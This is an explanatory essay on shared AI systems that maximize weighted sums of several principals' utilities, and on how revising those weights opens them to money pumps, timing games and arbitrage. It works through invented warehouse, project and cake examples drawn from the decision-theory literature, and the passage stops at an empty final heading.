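# Can Repeated Changes to a Shared AI's Objective Be Exploited? Money Pumps, Timing Games and Safe Revision Schedules

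## A shared AI, its weights, and three ways to profit when they change

A shared AI is one AI system that chooses actions on behalf of two or more principals: the people, firms or states whose interests it exists to serve. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, mention office software that a whole team controls, household robots that answer to a family, and a security system that several companies or nations run together. Principals rarely want exactly the same things, so whoever sets up such a system must settle how much each of them counts. The textbook method describes each principal's wishes by a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, and has the AI maximize a weighted sum of those numbers. For two principals, A and B, the objective is

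w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B

where U_A and U_B are the utility functions and the weights w_A and w_B add up to one. A revision is a change of the weights after the AI has begun to act. Revisions can be perfectly reasonable. They can also be expensive, because an outsider, or one of the principals, may find a way to profit from the gap between the old objective and the new one.

Critch and Russell illustrate the effect of the weights with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, and half a cake is worth 20. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds, Alice gets all of it. Raising her weight from 0.40 to 0.60 therefore changes nothing, but if it rises from 0.66 to 0.67, Bob loses his half. Anyone hoping to gain from a revision will look for thresholds like this one.

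### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for a weighted sum goes back to the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A policy, meaning a complete rule for what the AI does in every situation, is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell restate the theorem for an AI that acts in many steps. If the principals agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, then a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with the same weights at every step.

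We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The AI can pick randomly between two policies at the start, so it can reach any point on the line between them. The attainable points therefore fill a shape without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge, and each point on that edge is the farthest the shape reaches in some direction, which is given by the weights on A's and B's utilities.

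The theorem does not determine which weights to use. The weights also depend on the scale of the utility functions. If someone measures U_A in units half the size, every value of U_A doubles, and A's weight relative to B's must halve for the AI to behave as before. Re-estimating a principal's utilities on a new scale can therefore change the AI's objective even if the weights stay the same. The weighted-sum form is fairly robust. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes the Pareto conditions by a fixed amount and proves that the group's utility function then stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

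For revisions, the part that matters is "the same weights from the first step to the last". An AI that runs on one set of weights until June and another from July can easily follow a policy that some other policy beats for both principals. (Principals who hold different beliefs are another matter, since for them the best weights move with the evidence.)

### Why the weights move anyway

In Harsanyi's setting, the principals choose a policy once and then have no further role. Real principals remain involved after that choice. Critch and Russell acknowledge this at the end of their paper and leave the case where principals keep some control over the AI to future work.

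The rest of this section uses an invented example, including its numbers. Two food companies share an AI that manages their storage. Company A sells mostly frozen food and company B mostly cakes. A may drop its frozen line, after which U_A no longer describes what A wants. B may double in size and be able to afford its own AI, which would make its weight of 0.4 seem too low. Or the contract may expire after five years, reopening everything to negotiation. These are all honest reasons to revise the AI's objective, and few companies would probably sign an agreement that ruled them all out.

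A revision nevertheless creates a problem that Strotz (1955) described for a single consumer in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. The consumer chooses the spending plan that is best by his objective today. He generally abandons it later, even if his wishes and means turn out exactly as he expected, because it is no longer best by his objective at that time. This is called time inconsistency. Strotz showed that the consumer keeps to his plan only if he discounts the future at a constant rate, because then the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. The same problem arises when an AI weighs two principals instead of two years. A revision that changes their relative weights can overturn the AI's plan, even if everyone knew the date of the revision in advance.

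The effective weights can shift even when nobody changes the stated ones. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group discount the future differently, any Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities that doesn't make one member a dictator is time inconsistent. Suppose A counts next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, B counts them at 0.5, and the AI gives the two companies equal weights. Viewed from this year, B's stake in next year counts five ninths as much as A's. When next year comes and the AI applies its equal weights afresh, the two stakes count the same, so B has gained influence although the contract still specifies equal weights. Time inconsistency also seems common among people who decide for a group. When Jackson and Yariv had laboratory subjects act as social planners, three quarters favoured the present and fewer than two percent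 were time consistent.

### The professor and the three contracts

The standard illustration of exploitable preferences is a story that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955, in which a Mr. S. pays his department head for one change of post after another. Each switch costs $25 in the original, which Levy (2014) quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. In Gustafsson's (2022) version, from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a newly hired professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more, so he pays the dean $20 to switch. He then pays another $20 for contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers to C because it carries more prestige for only a little less money. But he also prefers A to B, again for the prestige, so he pays a third $20 to return to A. He now has his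 original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable at the time, that leaves the trader where it began but poorer. (Economists often call this a "Dutch book".) The professor loses money this way because his preferences are circular. A shared AI's preferences cannot be circular at any one moment, because the weighted sum gives each option a single number, which puts the options in order. If the weights stay fixed, the AI cannot be money-pumped over time either, because every trade it accepts must raise the same weighted sum, so a series of trades cannot leave it worse off by that measure.

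However, Gustafsson assumes that his agents' preferences stay constant throughout the trades, and a shared AI's preferences change when it is revised. In the example of the two companies, their AI rents one of two warehouses from the same landlord. The cold store gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 4, and the dry store gives A 4 and B 10. Each unit of money the AI spends from the companies' joint account lowers each company's utility by 1.

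With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the cold store scores 7.6 and the dry store 6.4, so the AI rents the cold store. The companies then change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the scores. The landlord offers to swap the leases for a fee of 1. Under the new weights, the swap adds 1.2 to the AI's score and the fee subtracts 1, so the AI accepts. Later the companies restore the old weights, the landlord offers the reverse swap for the same fee, and the AI accepts again. The AI is back in the cold store, but the two fees have left A with 8 instead of 10 and B with 2 instead of 4.

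The AI's objective was consistent on any given day, but without dates, its purchase record looks just like the professor's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats preferences that reverse over time separately from preferences that are stable but circular, a distinction that matters to a philosopher asking who is irrational. Levy quotes David Lewis's remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that the real fault lies in holding contradictory opinions, whether or not anyone exploits them. The two companies, however, lose the money whether or not their AI counts as irrational, so the number of people trying to exploit it matters a great deal to them.

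### Three channels

The landlord uses the first of three channels, in which an outsider sells the AI reversals of its own plans. This requires weights that change and later change back, and an AI that considers each offer separately. An AI that foresaw the second revision might refuse the first swap. Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that in money pumps and related arguments, the exploiter doesn't need to know more than the victim. Here, a published schedule of revisions would be enough.

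In the second channel, a principal profits by choosing when to ask for a revision. Suppose that either company may have the weights reset to match last month's sales, and that leases start in January and run for a year. B sells most of its cakes in December, when its share of sales rises from 40 to 60 percent. It asks for a reset at the turn of the year, and the AI rents the dry store. A regains its weight of 0.6 by February, but this helps it little because the lease has eleven months left. B has gained 6 and A has lost 6 without any outsider taking part. The next year, A may have the AI sign for the cold store in November at a surcharge of 1. Under the AI's November weights, the early lease scores 6.6, while waiting would lead to the dry store, which scores 6.4. Both companies then end up 1 worse off than if the AI had taken the cold store in January at the normal price. Economists call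 this a timing game, a contest in which the players gain by hastening or delaying a move.

The third channel is arbitrage between objectives, in which a dealer trades with the AI under one set of weights and again under the next. The companies own an import permit worth 6 to A and 1 to B. In January, with A's weight at 0.4, the permit scores 3.0, and a dealer buys it for 3.1. In February, with A's weight back at 0.6, it scores 4.0, and the dealer sells it back for 3.9. A single revision has left the companies with the same permit and 0.8 less in the joint account. If the weights had moved the other way, a dealer with his own permit could have sold it to the AI first and bought it back afterwards.

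Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through a case with the same structure, in which a consumer takes the AI's place and days take the place of principals. The consumer, Naif, owns 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. His utility for a day is the logarithm of what he consumes, and on the first day he weights the three days 1, ½ and ½. On the second day he weights the remaining two 1 and ½, so day two's weight relative to day three doubles. On the first day, a lone trader offers him 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units in exchange for his holding, which he values equally under that day's weights. The next morning the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, which he values equally under the new weights. Naif ends up with less on every day, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit out of the original six.

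This works only if the trader has no competitors. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market no such consumer makes a series of trades that strictly shrinks what he owns, because rival traders bid the prices back. In Laibson's example, competition returns Naif to his 3, 2 and 1. The result is reassuring where a shared AI buys something that many firms sell. It is much less reassuring where the AI deals with one landlord, or where only a few specialists follow the calendar of revisions. Competition among outsiders also offers no protection against a company that chooses its timing. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, an economics paper on the same kind of consumer, treats a plan that the consumer never revises as a way to mitigate the danger, but principals who want revisions have already rejected that remedy.

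### Waste and transfer

The companies' losses don't all harm the same people, even though they look alike on a balance sheet. The table shows the change in each company's utility relative to what it would have been if the AI had kept the cold store on normal terms and refused every deal.

| What happens | Company A | Company B | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pays for a swap to the dry store and a swap back | −2 | −2 | The landlord |
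| The AI pays for the swap to the dry store only | −7 | +5 | B and the landlord |
| B times its request before the lease | −6 | +6 | B |
| A rushes the lease at a surcharge | −1 | −1 | Whoever collects the surcharge |
| The AI sells the permit and buys it back | −0.8 | −0.8 | The dealer |

When both companies lose, the harm is pure waste from their point of view. The outcome is Pareto-dominated, meaning another available outcome was better for at least one of them and worse for neither. When one company gains at the other's expense, the harm is a transfer, which can also include waste. For example, after the single paid swap A has 3 and B has 9, but both would have done better if the AI had rented the dry store from the start without a fee.

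Only waste can be a money pump against the group. A pump leaves its victim poorer than if it had refused every trade, and whether a group is poorer can depend on the weights, because the group has no utility function apart from them. The single swap changes the companies' holdings from 10 for A and 4 for B to 3 and 9. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this lowers the group's utility from 7.6 to 5.4, but at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 it raises it from 6.4 to 6.6. The companies are arguing over those weights, so they can also dispute whether the group lost. The swap there and back leaves A with 8 and B with 2. Both have less than they started with, so no choice of weights makes this outcome better than the original. B can fairly call the single swap a correction of an unfair start, but neither company can say that of the double swap.

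Some waste occurs without a money pump, though. When A rushes the lease, the companies spend money to get ahead of each other, but nobody has led the AI through a cycle of trades.

A deal that scores worse under both the old and the new objective can still benefit one of the principals, so checking the objectives is no substitute for asking the principals. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and, in a competitive market, trades to 3, 2 and 1. The trade leaves him worse off by the weights he holds on each day. Yet if the days were principals, it would have transferred half a unit from day three to day one. Similarly, a deal that moved the two companies from 10 and 4 to 11 and 1 would score worse under both sets of weights, but A would still have a reason to want it.

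## Weights that swing back and forth between two principals

The landlord who swapped the two leases took 2 units from the companies' account. He could have taken a little more, and an AI built differently would have given him nothing. A simpler example, also invented, shows both points more clearly. Project X is worth 10 to principal A and nothing to principal B, and project Y is the reverse. The AI can hold only one project at a time, and each unit it spends from a shared budget costs each principal 1.

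At the start, A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. X scores 6 and Y scores 4, so the AI holds X. The principals then revise the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and later change them back. An outsider handles any change of project and charges 1.5 for it. Neither project pays out until after these revisions and any resulting changes of project.

| Weights (A, B) | What the outsider offers | Score if the AI refuses | Score if it accepts | A then has | B then has |
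|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | Nothing yet | 6 | – | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | Y in place of X, for 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | X in place of Y, for 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 | −3 |

Each purchase raises the AI's score by half a point under the weights in force at the time. But the AI finishes with the project it started with and a score of 3 instead of 6, and both principals have lost 3. The outsider can repeat the trades when the weights next swing. After four round trips he has collected 12, which is more than X was originally worth to A.

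### The most that one round trip can yield

The outsider could have charged up to 4 for the round trip. While A's weight is 0.4, Y scores 2 higher than X, so the AI will pay up to 2 to switch to Y. Once the old weights return, X scores 2 higher than Y, so the AI will pay up to 2 to switch back.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Write w for the original weights, w′ for the revised ones, and U(X) and U(Y) for the pairs of utilities that the projects give A and B. A dot means "multiply each principal's number by its weight and add". The highest price for moving to Y is w′·(U(Y) − U(X)), and the highest price for moving back is w·(U(X) − U(Y)). Their sum is

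(w − w′)·(U(X) − U(Y)) = 0.2 × 10 + (−0.2) × (−10) = 4

So the yield depends on how far the weights move and how much the principals disagree about X and Y. If A and B both preferred X by the same amount, the two terms would cancel, and the outsider would earn nothing however far the weights swung. The formula gives 2.4 for the two food companies' warehouses, of which the landlord took 2.

An outsider can profit even if the AI never changes its mind about which project is better. Suppose A's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then recovers, and the AI prefers X throughout. At 0.7 the AI will accept Y if the outsider adds 4 to the budget, and at 0.9 it will pay 8 to get X back, so the outsider again makes a profit of 4. The dealer in the import permit example made money the same way. Checking whether a revision would change the AI's current choice is therefore a poor test of whether the revision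 is safe.

Small swings add up as well. Ten dips of 0.02 in A's weight are worth as much to the outsider as one dip of 0.2, unless the cost of each deal cancels the profit. If the weights drift instead of jumping, he can wait until they reach their furthest point.

The AI can be exploited even if the weights change only once and never change back. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, studies a person who decides by taking a weighted sum of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. The shared AI uses the same formula, with principals in place of selves. When the selves' weights are discount rates on later goods, Pettigrew proves that if the relative weight of two later moments ever changes, someone can construct a pair of trades that leaves the person worse off at both. The same construction works for two principals. Suppose the AI's holdings are worth 10 to A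 and 10 to B, and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. An outsider offers to exchange them for holdings worth 0 to A and 18 to B, which raises the score from 10 to 10.8, so the AI accepts. The weights then change to 0.6 and 0.4, and the new holdings score 7.2. The outsider now offers holdings worth 8 to A and 7 to B, which score 7.6, and the AI accepts again. Both principals end up with less than the 10 they started with.

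### If the second project pays in the meantime

The example assumed that Y produced nothing while the AI held it. That is realistic for an unfinished building, but not for a delivery service. Suppose instead that each project pays out evenly over ten months, and that the AI moves to Y at the start and back to X after two months. B receives 2 from Y, and A receives 8 from X. After the two fees, A has 5 and B has −1. Both would still have done better if the AI had never moved.

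If the AI stays in Y for four months, B receives 4 and A receives 6. With six months left, going back to X is worth only 1.2 to the AI, so the outsider must lower his second fee to 1.2. The fees then total 2.7, and B ends up with 1.3. This is no longer a money pump, because B has gained while A has lost 6.7. The outsider has taken a commission on a transfer that the new weights called for.

Let s be the fraction of the term that the AI spends in Y. B gets 10s from the project, while the outsider can charge at most 2 for the first switch and 2(1 − s) for the second. B therefore comes out ahead at any fees the AI would accept if 10s exceeds 4 − 2s, which happens when s is greater than one third. Revisions that last a long time compared with the projects they affect are thus much less open to exploitation by outsiders than revisions that come and go within a single project.

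### An AI that sees the reversal coming

So far the AI has treated each offer as if it were the last, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls myopic choice. What the book calls a naive planner does slightly better, because it compares whole plans and starts on the one that looks best now, but it doesn't consider whether it will stick to that plan. The improvement makes no difference here. While A's weight is 0.4, the naive AI compares keeping X (4), moving to Y for good (4.5), and moving to Y and back (1), so it moves to Y, planning to stay. When the weights return, it makes a new plan and pays to switch back to X.

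A foresighted AI works backwards from the last offer. If it is sure that the old weights will return, it knows it would then buy X back, so switching to Y now would eventually leave it with X and 3 fewer units. Under its current weights, that outcome scores 1 and doing nothing scores 4, so it refuses.

Now let the chance of a reversal be p, and let the outsider's offer be good today only. If the AI accepts, it scores 4.5 when the new weights last and 1 when they don't. It should accept if

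(1 − p) × 4.5 + p × 1 > 4

which simplifies to 3.5p < 0.5, or p < 1/7. So an AI that puts the chance of reversal at 10 percent pays the 1.5, and in one case out of ten the principals end up 3 poorer. The AI has made a reasonable bet and lost it. The condition that the offer won't recur matters, because an AI that could buy the same switch next month at the same price would wait to see whether the weights held.

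An outsider can lower his price for a more doubtful AI. At a fee of 0.5 per switch, the AI accepts as long as p is below 0.6. But if the AI has the right odds, the outsider can expect to collect at most 2(1 − p) in total, however he divides his charges between the two switches. This limit falls to zero as the reversal becomes certain.

The AI runs into trouble when it misjudges p, the chance of reversal. If it believes p is 5 percent when it is really 50 percent, it will make every switch and have to undo half of them. In the 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv similarly conclude that where trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if consumers misjudge their own future behaviour. A person can at least look to his own habits, but a shared AI has to learn p from its principals, and B, who gains from the move to Y, has an incentive to tell it that the new weights will last.

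Foresight also stops the lone trader who exploited Laibson's consumer Naif. Laibson calculates that if the consumer knows how she will choose tomorrow, the smallest package she will accept is the 3, 2 and 1 units she already owns, so the trader earns nothing.

### Paying to keep what it already has

However, an outsider can also exploit the foresighted AI, before the weights move. At the start, A's weight is 0.6 and the AI holds X. The AI knows that A's weight will drop to 0.4, that the outsider will then offer a switch to Y for 1.5, this time under an irreversible contract, and that it will accept. By today's weights, that outcome scores only 2.5, while X scores 6. So if the outsider offers today to lock X in permanently, the AI will pay up to 3.5 for the lock.

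The myopic AI lost 3 over the round trip, while the foresighted AI can lose 3.5 to keep a project that nobody had yet tried to take.

If the outsider plans to charge the full 2 for the later switch, the lock is worth 4 to the AI today. This equals the earlier ceiling because it is the sum of the same two prices. With two round trips ahead and permanent contracts on sale at every stage, the AI can reason backward from the end. At the second dip it would pay 2 for Y, so before that dip it would pay 4 for X, at the first dip 6 for Y, and today 8 for X. Two round trips would also have cost a myopic AI at most 8. The worst-case cost of a schedule of reversals is therefore the same whether or not the AI foresees them, but the outsider collects earlier when it does.

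Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump has the same structure. The professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A and knows that the dean will make him up to three offers. The first lets him pay a small sum to keep A and end the offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if he refuses that, to swap A for C. He would accept the last offer because he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the small sum, and he pays because he prefers A even at that price. The book adds a longer version in which he pays over $1,000,000 for the contract he already had.

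This version is hard to dismiss because it relies on so few assumptions. The recommended choice is the professor's very first one, and it ends the dealing, so nobody has to argue about how he would reason after making a mistake.

Long leases, exclusivity clauses and cancellation penalties are ordinary commercial locks. The food companies' AI bought a lock when it signed for the cold store in November at a surcharge. According to Laibson, a commitment contract helps a consumer who knows she will change her mind only if it allows for unforeseen events, no third party can unravel it, and the chance of having made a mistake is small, because irreversible contracts are risky. The third-party condition looks especially hard to meet here, because once A's weight is 0.4, the AI will pay up to 2 to anyone who can get it out of the lock on X. If the AI foresees this, it won't buy the lock. Otherwise,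 the principals pay for the lock and then pay again to get out of it.

The price is the smaller part of the harm to B. If the new weights were meant to last, B was about to get a project worth 10. Instead, the AI has used a budget that partly belongs to B to stop B's larger weight from having any effect.

### Sticking to the plan

All these losses occur because the AI decides again at every stage. If it adopted the plan "keep X and buy nothing" at the start and kept to it, it would buy neither switches nor locks. This approach is called resolute choice, and it would also have protected the professor.

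*Money-Pump Arguments* sets out six versions of resolute choice and rejects each as an answer for a rational person. Some of the objections weaken and others get stronger when the agent is a machine that several parties own.

In the simplest version, the agent follows the plan although it now prefers something else. Gustafsson objects that the agent's reason for following the plan no longer holds. The plan made sense because it led to something better than the alternative at the time, but at the moment of temptation the alternative is different, and the agent prefers it. In the two-project case, the AI keeps X although Y scores higher under its current weights. This pleases A, but the AI is ignoring the revision that B has just negotiated.

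In another version, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. Gustafsson answers that if the professor has to give up his preferences to escape the dean, the money-pump argument has succeeded, since it was meant to show that those preferences were flawed. This objection doesn't matter to the two principals, who aren't defending a theory and would be glad to stop the pump by any means. But for them, changing preferences to fit the plan means restoring the old weights, which cancels the revision.

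A third version says that an agent who has adopted a plan can no longer break it. Gustafsson points out that this is implausible for people, because anyone who has made a plan knows he can still abandon it, but engineers can make it true of software. He also objects that the power to bind oneself is an extra option that wasn't part of the original problem, and that once it is available, someone can charge for it. The seller of locks does this. If the principals build in the restriction on the first day at no charge, he has nothing to sell them, but they must decide then which switches the AI will never be allowed to make.

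Two more versions give the agent a preference for keeping its word or for not being exploited. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason in itself to follow it, and that a missed chance to save money is a sunk cost. The last version has the agent keep to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, which doesn't help because the AI does prefer to deviate.

In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that a competent agent who would rather be better off than worse off can be exploited only if it is "disunified", meaning that it decides issues one at a time. A unified agent makes a single choice among complete sequences of actions, so it won't pick "X, then Y, then X, minus 3" when "X throughout" is available. An agent with foresight can still be disunified, because it may predict its later choices perfectly yet leave them to be made later. On this view, money-pump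 arguments give an agent reason to have orderly preferences if it intends to decide piecemeal. Rabinowicz doesn't claim that people should stop deciding piecemeal. Unifying decisions over time is often burdensome and inconvenient, and a person's self-control may not reach far enough into the future.

A shared AI is disunified because its principals have kept the right to change its objective, so it may choose under different weights before and after a revision. The AI could easily exercise self-control, but unifying its choices would require deciding now, under one agreed objective, what it will do after every possible revision.

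A middle way avoids this requirement. According to Rabinowicz, Edward McClennen, the philosopher who did most to defend resolute choice, thinks a later self has a reason to follow an earlier self's plan when the plan is a fair compromise that benefits every self involved. He doesn't think that merely making a plan binds the later self. Such a compromise exists for the full round trip. The plan "Buy no switch that you expect to reverse before it pays off" leaves both A and B 3 better off than the pump does, and the AI could endorse it under either set of weights. No such plan exists for a single lasting revision, because keeping X gives everything to A and moving to Y gives everything to B. Resolute choice can therefore eliminate waste by agreement, but it can't settle a transfer between A and B without favoring one of them.

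### Rival outsiders

Competition constrains the people who deal with the AI, whereas the defences so far change the AI itself. Laibson and Yariv's theorem, that money pumps cannot exist in a competitive market, holds even for consumers whose beliefs about their own future behaviour are completely wrong.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* states the assumptions the proof needs. At each date, a consumer's utility must be time-separable, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each period. Each term must rise with consumption, but at a decreasing rate. Consumers must also predict prices correctly, and the market must be in competitive equilibrium, where everyone trades at the same rates and supply equals demand.

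The theorem doesn't apply to a monopolist because he sets a personal price at each visit. On the second morning the lone trader took 0.54 of the units Naif held for the following day and gave him only 0.38 more for the current one. He could get that rate because he knew how impatient Naif had become overnight. In the competitive version of the example, Naif gives up 0.5 and receives 0.5. His impatience doesn't move the market price, so he can trade back and forth without his holdings losing value.

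In the two-project case, competition would push the fee for a switch down to the cost of carrying it out. If that cost is 0.1, a round trip wastes 0.2, which hardly matters. But if moving between projects costs 1.5 in legal work and idle machinery, A and B still lose 3 per round trip, even though no outsider makes a profit. The theorem covers only exploitation, so the AI could still spend money moving things back and forth.

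It may also take many rivals to bring margins down. Laibson compares how far profit margins fall as competitors enter, when buyers judge the value of offers with some random error. If the errors are evenly spread within limits, going from 10 sellers to 100 cuts the margin to a tenth. If they follow a bell curve, the margin falls only to 61 percent of its 10-seller level, and with a million sellers it is still at 32 percent. An AI that can't tell exactly how good an offer is may therefore keep paying well above cost even in a market with many sellers. Competition among sellers of locks saves the principals the 4 units, but a cheap lock on X still shuts B out as firmly as an expensive one.

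Separability is the assumption most likely to fail for long projects. Laibson and Yariv themselves constructed a case where it fails, and a money pump then survives in a competitive market. In the version that *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives, the consumer on day one cares only about what she will consume on day three. Her utility on day two is

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1

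where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are her consumption on the three days. Working through her choice on day two shows something odd. As long as she consumes on both remaining days, any extra wealth makes her spend more than the whole of it at once, so less is left for day three. On day one she foresees this, and the best thing she can do for day three is to throw some of her wealth away. No outsider has to cheat her. A shared AI could find itself in a similar position if a larger budget would tempt it, after the next revision, to abandon a half-built project.

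In the same paper, Larry Selden and Xiao Wei propose an alternative to separability called effective consistency. A plan is effectively consistent if a naive planner and a foresighted one would consume the same amounts at all prices, and if some unchanging utility function would also lead to those amounts. The consumer's spending then looks as if her tastes had stayed the same, even though they changed. Selden and Wei prove that for two broad classes of such preferences there is a competitive equilibrium without money pumps, whether or not utility is separable.

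Selden and Wei's formula implies that Naif, for example, spends exactly like a man with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓, even though his own weights shift. At equal prices, that means 3, 2 and 1 units. The match holds because his utility is logarithmic. For a more general family of utility functions, Selden and Wei find no fixed set of tastes that would produce the same behaviour. Their result also holds only in a market. They note that a consumer of this kind remains vulnerable to a series of carefully chosen trades, and the lone trader's profit from Naif is an example.

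The idea suggests which revisions to a shared AI are harmless. Suppose the AI divides a yearly budget between A and B, with logarithmic utility for each, and the weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 after the first year. The revision changes how the AI splits the second year's money, but not how much of the total it saves for that year. A naive AI and a foresighted one therefore act the same way, and neither has an earlier choice to reverse. X and Y can't be divided gradually like this, which is a large part of why it is so profitable when the weights swing back.

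### Whether the loss shows that anything is wrong

Pettigrew takes up exploitability because it threatens his own theory. The present self keeps changing, so a person who gives his present self the most weight will change the weights as time passes, and his preferences will sometimes flip. In Pettigrew's example, the person's friend has spare tickets to two musicals. In the morning the person prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little to have that ticket instead of a free one for *In the Heights*. By the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays a little to switch to the ticket he could have had for free. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, following a line of economists that goes back to Strotz, holds that anyone open to this kind of loss is irrational.

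Pettigrew accepts that the person is exploitable but denies that this makes him irrational. It is irrational to choose an option that is sure to turn out worse than another. But Pettigrew says that having changeable preferences isn't such a choice, because no other preferences are sure to serve the person better. If the person had liked *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved money in this case. But if the friend had offered the tickets only in the morning, he would have taken the ticket that his actual morning self liked less. He also has no particular reason to expect this exact pair of offers.

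He then considers a stronger reply. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can also be led into sure losses, and in that case a mathematical result does show that something is wrong. For any such set of beliefs, another set that obeys the laws does better on average over all the bets the person might face, however the world turns out. Calculating that average requires a fixed scale for valuing the winnings. A person whose preferences change has no such scale, because their morning and afternoon selves value the same evening differently.

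In a note in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson grants that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences. Brian Hedden compares a person at different times to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each act rationally but reach a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson replies that the players have different preferences, while the professor's earlier and later selves have the same ones and ought to be able to coordinate. The shared AI has different preferences before and after a revision, so it resembles Hedden's two players in this respect.

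So Pettigrew's conclusion seems right for the AI. Its objective was coherent on every day of the round trip, and the principals had honest reasons for changing it. If they accused its engineer of building an irrational machine, the engineer would have a good defence.

It helps the principals themselves much less. Pettigrew's friend isn't trying to make money out of him, but anyone who makes the right pair of offers to an AI with a budget and a public calendar of revisions can gain up to 4 units per swing. If making those offers costs less than that, somebody probably will. The missing scale of value is also less of a problem here. A and B disagree about X and Y, but each unit of the budget is worth 1 to both, so both would count the 3 units as lost. Pettigrew's morning and afternoon selves would also agree about their ticket money, but they are one person, whereas B can lose 3 units because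 of a revision that A asked for.

The principals may disagree about how cautious the AI should be. When the outsider offers Y for 1.5, A is better off if the AI refuses, whether or not the new weights last. B gains 8.5 if they last and loses 3 if they don't, so B wants the AI to accept unless the chance of a reversal is above 74 percent. The AI, which weights A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, refuses once that chance exceeds about 14 percent.

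## Weights that follow a rule fixed at the start

The outsider in the two-project example made money because the principals changed the weights in a way the AI's original plan didn't include. But the original plan can also call for the weights to change, in which case an AI that changes them is following the plan. This happens when the principals have different beliefs about the future, or when some of them care less than others about later benefits. In both cases, the AI can be exploited if it keeps the weights fixed.

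### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell add a complication to the example of the robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90 percent sure it is red, Bob is 90 percent sure it is green, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake. They still disagree even though each knows what the other thinks.

If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same by his own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to the split.

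A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the cake's colour doesn't affect how much anyone values a slice when the robot cuts it. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly two thirds, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could let the colour break the tie, but Bob would then never get more than half. Critch and Russell check every case and find that at least one of the two always expects less than 27.

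They prove that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability which that principal gave to what the AI has since observed. (Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already derived a version of this result on his own.) With equal starting weights and a red cake, the calculation is

Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice is now above two thirds and gets the whole cake.

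The proof relies on an imaginary coin. The coin lands on Alice's side with a probability equal to her weight, in which case the world works as she believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes, and only his utility counts. Maximizing the weighted sum is the same as doing as well as possible in this imaginary world. An agent there who sees a red cake would update its estimate of how the coin landed using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting probabilities to evidence. The probability of Alice's side rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which becomes her new weight. The real AI has no such coin. It raises Alice's weight to settle a bet between her and Bob, not because it has judged her the wiser of the two.

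The weights are multiplied again at each new observation, so small disagreements can add up. Suppose Alice and Bob make opposite forecasts on each of ten days before the cake arrives, each with 60 percent confidence, and Alice is right on seven of them. Her weight rises from 0.5 to 0.84, so the robot gives her the whole cake. After a single day's disagreement, her weight would have been at most 0.6, and the robot would have split the cake. She would have wanted that too, because a 60 percent chance of a whole cake is worth 18 to her and a certain half is worth 20.

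If the principals share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. So a schedule of weight changes can be public and have everyone's agreement, yet still be wasteful. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that red and green are equally likely, and they sign a contract that gives Alice a weight of 0.7 if the cake is red and Bob a weight of 0.7 if it is green. Each expects 15 under the contract, but splitting the cake evenly would have given each of them 20.

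### Taking the bet back

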